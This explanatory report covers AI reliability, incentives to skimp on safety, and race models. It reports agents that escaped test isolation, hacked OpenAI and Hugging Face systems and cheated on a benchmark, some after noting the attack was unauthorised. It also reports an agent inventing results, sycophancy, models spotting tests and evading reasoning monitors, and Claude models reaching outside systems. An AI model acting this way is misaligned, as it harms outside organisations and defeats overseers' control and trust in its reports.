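### Reliability and delegation

A system that works alone for hours has to be much more reliable than one that answers single questions. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step finishes the task 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). If the error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, it finishes 90 per cent of the time. The agent has no new skills, but it can now do jobs that were not worth giving it before. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the example exaggerates the effect.

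Current AI systems still invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading medical advice. Bengio and colleagues concluded in early 2026 that no combination of existing methods eliminates such failures, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Agents make the problem worse because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm. Careful users therefore have to check the work, which for some jobs takes longer than doing it themselves.

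Unreliability also limits how much work attackers can delegate to AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but it overstated its findings and invented results, so the attackers had to check its output by hand. A more reliable agent would have made the campaign more dangerous, so reliability and safety can also conflict.

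Developers may also hold a model back because they don't trust it themselves. Axios reported in November 2026, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most capable internal models can be safely released (summarised in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). If those employees are right, better safety measures would let the public use models that already exist.

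These cases suggest that poor reliability and safety can limit the use of AI, but they don't measure how much more work ordinary customers would delegate if errors became rarer. Customers can also trust a system more than it deserves. They may prefer an assistant that agrees with them, so use could grow without any improvement in safety. Ren and colleagues found more of this tendency to agree with users in more capable models.

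### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It reduced their safeguards to see what they were capable of, and tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got past the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

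The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that seemed impossible, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

OpenAI already had protections that would probably have helped. In later trials, the instructions and software that surround its public models made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal team had seen some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did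 not realise what it meant.

The consequences fit the claim that failures slow development. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. In late August it reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. Monitoring the tests from the start would almost certainly have cost less.

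The setback was limited, though, and by mid-November OpenAI had released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Political pressure may also be misdirected. The models in July escaped during an internal test, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to how companies deploy and contain models.

### Who was at fault

Much of the news coverage used the word "rogue", as Fatimah (2026) did in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, called the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism. He counted three major cases by September of agents escaping their test environments, one of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

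Woodward and Rogoyski object that calling the models "rogue" shifts responsibility away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the tests properly. They say the models did what their operators had asked, which was to find complex paths through a computer system, and that the operators had not reliably enforced any limits.

OpenAI's evidence supports this only in part. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then continued, while others declined to take part. The limits of the task were therefore clear enough for some agents to respect them, even without enforcement.

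However, people also contributed to the agents' tendency to cheat. Similar cheating became more common during one of the main model's training runs, which rewarded it. OpenAI's staff designed that training and decided which protections to leave out of the tests, so the company is responsible, even though the models' behaviour was part of the cause. OpenAI needs both stronger isolation, to make it harder for an agent to escape, and different training, to make an agent less likely to try.

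Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. He argued in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

### Failures that customers do not see

Even if customers pay for safer products, they may pay mainly for the kinds of safety they notice. Suppose an assistant's everyday mistakes cost each of a million customers $10 a year. The developer could charge up to $10 million a year more if it fixed them. Suppose the assistant also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, mostly to people who never bought it. The expected harm is $100 million a year, ten times the harm from everyday mistakes. But a developer worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $5 million a year. It therefore has twice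 as much financial reason to fix the everyday mistakes as to prevent the disaster.

Concordia AI's monitoring is consistent with this. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, but that safety against loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI, had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, according to headlines in its *AI Safety in China*. Dishonesty is one early warning sign, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. In Concordia's 2025 report, only four models scored above 80 on an honesty test, and 30 per cent scored below 50.

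Reviews of the developers found a similar weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) judged their measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" and gave most companies close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), no company earned more than a C- for existential safety, the lowest-scoring area. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to agreed danger limits. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and its grades rest on reviewers' judgement, but Concordia reached a similar conclusion using tests.

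The commercial explanation fits protection against biological weapons less well. An AI-assisted biological attack would be rare and catastrophic, and a safeguard against it would do little for ordinary customers day to day. Yet this is one of the most heavily defended areas. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get round the biological safeguards of one leading model as those of another released six months earlier. Something other than customer demand, perhaps fear of public blame or of regulation, must have motivated that work.

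Misuse may also get more attention because it is easier to test. An expert can ask a model for help with a weapon and see whether it refuses, but nobody can stage a real loss of control.

Even where testing is easy, progress can look better than it is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update to the review by Bengio and colleagues, found that safeguards were improving but that skilled attackers still got past them about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7 per cent of the time, so a safeguard could impress a customer by stopping 93 per cent of single attempts and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

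Greater capability can make hidden failures harder to find. Models are learning to tell safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable (Fattahi, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In November 2026, OpenAI found that its more capable new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the previous version, but showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested (OpenAI safety documentation, quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, the kind of protection that OpenAI had extended after the July incident. Its better score on the workplace tasks may therefore reflect safer behaviour, a greater ability to recognise tests, or both.

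## How competition creates pressure to cut safety

A company without competitors can easily accept losing a point or two of performance to safety work, because its customers have nowhere else to go. If it has a close rival, the same loss may let the rival overtake it. Both companies then have a reason to skip some safety work. If both do, neither gets ahead and both systems become more dangerous.

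Researchers have built mathematical models of when this pressure leads to disaster. Nobody has measured most of the numbers these models need, so their results are poor forecasts. The models are more useful for working out which conditions make a race dangerous and whether those conditions hold in AI.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

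Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much each team dislikes losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader's is higher by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if it takes too many precautions, the follower can overtake it by taking fewer. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to make up the gap, so its own safety must be just below s − Δ. Its expected value is then about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat instead, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower gets s(1 − e). Overtaking pays if

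s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore stay in front with any safety level up to Δ/e. Since safety cannot exceed 1, it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the same reason: at that level, the follower's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk. With a lead of 0.3, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
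|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

The formula relies on the follower acting in its own interest. A follower that dropped all its precautions just to pressure the leader could force the leader's safety down to about 0.3 at any level of enmity.

Both teams may lose from the race. At e = 0.6, the leader's expected value is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4). If the leader could choose s = 1 without being overtaken, it would get 1 and the follower 0.4, twice as much for each. But the leader knows that the follower would then get almost 0.7 by overtaking. To get the higher values, they need an agreement that the follower can't profitably break.

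The danger depends on how large the lead is relative to the capability a team loses by being completely safe, which is a whole point in these units. Suppose complete safety lowers a model's score by only 2 points out of 100, and the leader is 0.6 points ahead. The lead is again 0.3 of the loss, so at e = 1 the chance of disaster is still 70 per cent. If researchers halve the loss to 1 point, the leader's safety doubles to 0.6. Safety methods that sacrifice less capability therefore make racing less dangerous, but even a loss that customers would hardly notice can lead to disaster if the teams are close enough.

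These figures probably overstate the danger in one respect. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each bit of safety a team gives up adds the same amount of risk, but a sensible team would drop its least useful precautions first.

### What makes losing so bad

Enmity sounds like an emotion, but it is really a comparison between two losses:

e = (own success − rival's success) ÷ (own success − disaster)

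If a company values its own success at $100 billion, a rival's at $40 billion and a disaster at zero, e is 0.6. If it also counts the harm to everyone else, and so values a disaster at minus $900 billion, e falls to 0.06, and the company would choose complete safety even with a lead of 0.3. A company that counts only its own losses is therefore more dangerous.

Governments may have high enmity (e) because some officials fear a rival state's control of powerful AI almost as much as they fear an accident, which puts e close to 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

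### More rivals and better information

The average lead shrinks as more teams join. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best team is on average a third of a point ahead of one rival, but only a sixth of a point ahead of the nearest of four. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
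|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams increased the risk in every case here. It can reduce the risk when capability varies much more between teams than in these cases and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

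Models seem to give opposite answers about whether secrecy between AI companies improves safety. In one model, teams are safest when they do not know even their own capability, because a team that learns it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to drop precautions. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites earlier work by Emery-Xu and others in which publishing capabilities usually reduced risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guaranteed victory.

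### Cheaper compute and subsidies

Jensen and colleagues themselves studied what happens when a government changes the price of compute. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning, but can also make its system harder to keep safe. How much harder depends on a number, θ, which is high when the safety tax is high. The odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

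(safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

and performance is proportional to (performance compute)^β. The exponents α and β describe how quickly each kind of work pays off.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and compute becomes so cheap that a developer doubles both kinds of spending. This multiplies its odds of a safe outcome by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). If θ is 2, odds of 3 to 1 fall to about 2.1 to 1, so the chance of a safe outcome drops from 75 to 68 per cent. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 78 per cent. In general, cheaper compute makes a race between identical developers more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β. The tax may be low, or even negative, for products such as self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe.

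A subsidy for just one developer can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Unless θ was low, a small subsidy made disaster more likely. A very large one made disaster almost impossible, because the other developer could no longer compete, leaving the subsidised one free to concentrate on safety.

Subsidising a developer that is behind can also backfire. When the safety tax is high, the subsidy narrows the gap between rivals, and both then cut safety to get ahead. Jensen and colleagues found it better in that case to subsidise the more productive developer. Helping the less productive one makes sense only when the tax is low. Supporting the more safety-conscious developer usually helps if it is much more cautious than its competitors, but often does harm if the difference is small.

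These results come from numerical examples, mainly with two developers, so they show what can happen but not how often. The model also leaves out any harm from concentrating power in one company, which makes the very large subsidy look better than it would be in practice.

### Whether fear of disaster is enough

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that rivals would not slow down by themselves, however bad the disaster they risked. Suppose a new AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, whichever of two companies deploys it, and one company is sure that the other is about to do so. Deploying first gives that company a 50 per cent chance of a prize worth 100. Waiting gives it nothing and leaves the risk of disaster unchanged. It is therefore better off by 50 on average if it goes first, whether it would lose 10 or 10 million in a disaster.

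The damage from a disaster cancels out of the companies' decision to deploy. As the potential damage grows, more deployments become harmful on balance, but the companies still go ahead with them. Tan calls this range the "suicide region" and proposes closing it by imposing heavy liability on whoever deploys an unsafe system or by making the winner share the prize. Sharing the prize would also lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

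The argument assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If one company's restraint made the other more likely to wait, it would also make disaster less likely, and the harm from a disaster would no longer cancel out. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that cooperation can last if the expected harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. They studied developers deciding whether to start a race, while Tan assumes the race is already under way.

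*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that care only about profit and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time in response to each other. Safety research advances steadily, regardless of what the firms do. There is no danger while both firms' AI capabilities stay within what safety research can handle, but if either firm gets ahead of it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, though both firms gain if they advance together.

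Suppose profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both firms develop at full speed, and safety research advances half as fast. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by only 10 per cent a year, but they run no risk of disaster. Both therefore prefer slowing down to racing if racing would carry a constant disaster rate of more than 10 per cent a year.

That preference is not always enough, because each firm still wants to get ahead. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms always race when the risk is low and that steady racing can't last when the risk is high. In between, either outcome is possible, because each firm does best to match what it expects its rival to do. A public commitment or a government meeting could then help just by changing those expectations.

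Secrecy makes this kind of restraint harder. If a firm can develop a better model for months before its rival notices, it can build a larger lead before the rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level only once, so information can give them a reason to cut safety but cannot help them enforce restraint. AI companies make such decisions repeatedly, so the argument for openness is more relevant to them.

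### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Companies would hurry even without a prize for coming first, because profits are worth more the sooner they arrive and because companies ignore much of the risk they impose on others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate these reasons for hurrying. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any lab wipes out all of them. If no catastrophe happens, one lab wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

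With three labs, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.75 per cent. Getting its profits sooner contributes 0.25 percentage points of this, and better odds of winning the prize contribute 2.5. Arriving earlier also adds risk, but because a catastrophe would hit all three labs, each counts only a third of the risk its own speed adds. A lab will therefore delay by a month only if the same delay by all three would reduce the monthly risks, added up over the whole period, by at least 8.25 percentage points (3 × 2.75).

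A common rule that slowed every lab equally would leave their odds of winning unchanged, so the labs as a group would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.25 points. The prize accounts for 7.5 points of the 8-point difference, and the risk that each lab ignores accounts for the other 0.5.

| Scenario with three labs | Compute spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
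|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These numbers are less precise than they look. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability, then set how much speed matters in winning the prize so that the model reproduced that share. The 7.5 points are therefore the part that the other two reasons do not explain, not a measurement of how much companies want to win.

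The result also depends on which cause is removed first. Making the prize independent of speed closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If labs already take full account of the risk they cause, the same change closes 39 per cent. The two causes strengthen each other, so neither order is more correct, and the average is 65 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, Gan's method stops working, because impatience and ignored risk alone would make labs race faster than he assumed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for the chance of catastrophe, although those estimates do not assume development at full speed.

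One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs slows to 0.06 per cent, the others slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. In the model, publishing every discovery immediately would work as well as the common rule, because no lab could then get ahead. In practice, labs would keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

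More labs again make the race worse. With two labs, each spends 11 per cent of its compute on capability and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With four, each spends 95 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 81 per cent. In these calculations, each additional lab brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, kept the industry's total resources fixed. According to Gan, they found that dividing the industry among more developers shifts resources towards speed. More competitors can therefore increase the danger even if they add no resources.

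### People and language models in a race game

Models like these assume that decision-makers calculate well. Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simple race game, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared them with language models playing the same game. Two players act as AI companies. In each round, both secretly choose Safe, which moves them forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves them forward by 1.5 and also earns more money. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and the player in front at the end wins a prize of 100. Only the winner then risks losing everything, with a probability that grows with the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe. The maximum probability is 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

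A rough calculation shows how strongly the prize rewards a single Unsafe choice. If both players choose Safe in all nine rounds, each can expect 59, including half the prize. If one player chooses Unsafe just once and the other never does, the first player wins the whole prize. Its chance of losing everything is only 10 per cent even in the riskiest version, so it can expect about 99. If it chose Unsafe in every round, it could expect only 12.

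In theory, players will mostly choose Unsafe throughout the low-risk version, start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent in the 60 per cent version, and start with Safe and then copy the opponent in the 90 per cent version. But Domingos and Han found no clear difference in people's behaviour between the two riskier versions. People's later choices seemed to depend more on the opponent's last move, whether they were ahead or behind, and their own first move. The findings about later choices came from exploratory analysis, which is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

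Pham and colleagues tested seven language models and found that they shared no single strategy. Frontier models tended towards extreme policies, while people varied more. Two models could choose Unsafe about equally often but react quite differently to risk or to falling behind. In games with three to five players, adding competitors did not consistently make the models more or less cautious, unlike in the theories above.

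Some models recalled the game's rules well but lost track of the current position or miscalculated expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic or changing the codes they used for their answers could change their later choices, even though the rules stayed the same. Language models therefore seem a poor substitute for people in studies of how companies or governments would race. The human results are more informative, but the game leaves out shared disasters because only the winner can suffer the setback.

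### Which assumptions matter most

The models differ most in what the winner gets, who suffers a disaster and what caution costs.

| Model | What the winner gets | Who suffers a disaster | What caution costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its own success, worth e more than a rival's | Every team | Speed |
| Jensen and colleagues | The whole prize | Every developer | Compute |
| Tan | Nearly everything | Both sides equally | First place |
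| Fudenberg and Koh | Higher profits while it leads | Both firms | Time |
| Gan | A prize on top of its ordinary value | Every lab | Time |
| Pham and colleagues | A prize of 100 | The winner alone | Speed and income |

The gap between first and second place matters in all of these models. If second place is nearly as good as first, e is close to zero in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and the leader can choose complete safety. Investors do not seem to regard second place in AI as worthless. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI sought funding at about $1.4 trillion. However, investors might value both companies this highly even if they expected only one to survive, as long as they did not know which, so market values alone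 can't show whether the winner will take everything.

Whether others share the harm from a disaster depends on its size. The July break-in at Hugging Face harmed OpenAI itself, which gave the company its own reason to prevent another. Tan expects that smaller accidents like this will not slow a race, because the prize for winning remains. OpenAI slowed down briefly afterwards, which only partly fits Tan's prediction.

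How much developers give up for safety depends on the precaution. With better training methods, they give up almost nothing for some safety measures, and reliability can even attract customers. But if they must wait until safety research catches up, as in the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, they lose time. No training method removes that delay, although faster safety research can shorten it.

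### Calls for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,300 people had signed by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The request makes sense if each company fears that its rivals would not slow down if it did. Tools that let companies and governments check one another's progress would also reduce the secrecy that makes restraint hard to sustain.

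In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. Amodei followed this in November with a plan for legislation.

In Gan's model, a common rule would maximise the labs' combined profits, which gives competitors a reason to ask for limits on their own industry. Their support therefore does not prove either public spirit or bad faith. Critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The model does not resolve this concern, because it leaves out what customers would lose from slower progress.

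The calls alone did not end the race. Basu reported that on 29 September OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant. Altman also said that the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. This looks like what the models of competition predict, but executives can ignore warnings for many reasons, and Basu's account of the report does not show that competition was the cause.

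### The White House Accord

Also on 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

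- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
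- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The concern about break-ins followed several real cases, including four that Anthropic had reported, in which its Claude models reached the internet from tests and then accessed other organisations' systems without permission. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

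The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight extends.

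The commitments cover how carefully companies develop AI, but not how fast. Gan therefore concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. To test the effect of extra safety work alone, he modelled every lab raising the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The labs responded by putting more compute into capability as well, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 54 per cent. When he combined the same increase in safety work with a common rule on speed, the chance fell to 4 per cent.

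A reduction of 21 points would still be valuable, but the accord sets no level of safety spending. Gan's model also cannot show how well the audits would work. They might prevent failures not caused by a shortage of compute, such as OpenAI's decision not to monitor its July tests. Good monitoring costs little compared with training a frontier model, so companies might continue it even under pressure from rivals.

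The accord does less to help competitors trust one another. The auditors report to each company's own board, and the company need not publish their findings. A lab that wants to slow down therefore can't rely on these audits to learn whether the other signatories are slowing down too. The audits also don't cover Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which have not signed.

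## What national control costs in capability

Countries without frontier AI developers have little say in how fast or how carefully foreign ones work, but they can choose how much to rely on them. A country that adopts foreign frontier models gets the best AI available, but another state can then cut off its access. It can avoid that risk by using only AI it controls, but those systems are weaker.

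Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, says weaker AI could hurt a country in three ways. Its firms would have to compete with foreign firms that have better tools. AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings could overwhelm its officials. And its enemies could attack with stronger models than its defenders have. Leicht expects even small differences to matter, as they do in high-frequency trading, where firms build costly infrastructure to save microseconds. That is plausible for cyberattacks, but most work is less directly competitive. For example, a hospital will not lose its patients to a hospital abroad because it plans its operations with a year-old model.

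A country that falls behind may also be unable to catch up. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled competing blocs that differ in how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. The blocs converged under some conditions, but under others, better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforced one another in the leading bloc until its rivals could no longer close the gap.

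### How fast the frontier moves

The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models, according to CNAS figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Five American technology companies may put more than $700 billion into capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). By comparison, the European Commission invited bids in July for up to seven large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment.

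Two trends determine what it takes to keep up. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run have cost about 3.5 times as much each year since 2020. Meanwhile, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. If a frontier training run costs $500 million today, these rates give:

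| | Training a frontier model | Matching today's frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $500 million | $500 million |
| In one year | $1.75 billion | $177 million |
| In two years | $6.1 billion | $63 million |

A country that spends $500 million every year can therefore train better and better models and still fall about six and a half months further behind each year. Cheaper chips would slow this somewhat. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that shortages of power, capital and data may be slowing growth at the frontier. But a newcomer would also need the experience of the leading laboratories, which is hard to buy.

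Most countries can download a fairly good model instead of training one. In July 2026 the British and American governments compared Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model at hacking, with the best closed models. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 steps on average and the leading American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference.

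It is unclear how much of the lag remains. K3's successor, released in October, is far better at hacking, but American models have also improved since July.

### What control costs at each layer

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a state with little AI of its own can afford several kinds of control, but can't afford to train frontier models as fast as the leaders do. Their cost estimates are rough.

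| Layer | What the state controls | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Data centres that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and rules | Training and operational data, and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for lawyers and institutions |
| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
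| Testing and talent | Staff who can judge, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Frontier training | A new model that can compete with the leaders' | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, plus data centres |

Besides spending money, a government that runs its own inference usually has to accept an open-weight model, unless a foreign developer agrees to install a better one in the government's data centres. Even the open-weight model needs a lot of hardware. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3.

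Control over data costs little money, but it can reduce capability if a state closes off access to it. Song and colleagues point out that closed datasets become less useful as fewer people work with them. They also warn that a country whose rules differ sharply from those of the United States and China may find it harder to get frontier models.

Local data can also make control and capability complementary. English makes up nearly half of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text, and Arabic makes up less than 1 per cent. A weaker model trained further on good Arabic text may therefore serve an Egyptian clinic better than a stronger one trained mainly on English. Skilled testers also help, because they can tell a government which foreign model is worth buying.

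Britain shows how far a fairly rich dependent state can get. Its public computing capacity for AI grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, mainly because of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts of power, while a single frontier training cluster draws about 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski think Britain is gaining real control over inference, testing and national models. Britain can't ensure on its own that American frontier models will stay available.

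A country that controls one layer of AI development often still depends on other countries for the next. About 70 per cent of the projects that CNAS tracks have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Japan, for example, is strong in industrial data, and its Noetra project is using Japanese data to build models for robots. But the project's planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the US government would still have power over the hardware.

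The largest cost of a national model may come from protecting it. Leicht fears that governments will push firms and officials towards weaker domestic products through taxes, regulation and public purchasing. For a country with a €3 trillion economy, a €200 million model is cheap if nobody has to use it. If the government makes firms use it and output falls by just 0.1 per cent as a result, the country loses €3 billion a year.

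### A formal model of sovereignty and openness

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat the choice as a planning problem. A government divides a budget among data (D), computing power (C), control over models (M) and "norms" (N), which means fitting AI to local languages and values. Each is a number between 0 and 1, and sovereignty is their weighted average:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

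The weights add up to 1 and reflect the government's priorities. Spending x on data, computing or norms gives a capacity of 1 − e^(−ax), where a is how well the country turns money into results. With a = 1, the first unit of spending raises capacity from 0 to 0.63 and the second only to 0.86. A government should therefore keep moving money to whichever of the four would gain most from it.

Control over models follows the same curve, plus a bonus of θ × D × C, because data and the computers to train on it are of little use without each other. If θ is 0.4, the bonus is 0.064 for a country with D = 0.8 and C = 0.2, and 0.1 for a country with 0.5 of each.

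The government also chooses its openness, O, from 0 (no foreign technology or cooperation) to 1 (full participation in international networks). It tries to make this total as large as possible:

W = αS + (1 − α)·g·ln(1 + kO) − λpO

Here α is the weight it gives to sovereignty. The numbers g and k describe how much it gains from openness, with each further step bringing less than the last. The final term is the cost of exposure to foreign pressure, where p is the exposure that each unit of openness adds and λ is how much the government minds the risk. The best level is where one more step of openness would add as much exposure as benefit:

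O* = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

If the formula gives a result below 0 or above 1, the best level is 0 or 1. With g = 1 and k = 4, for example:

| Weight on sovereignty (α) | Exposure cost (λp) | Best openness (O*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
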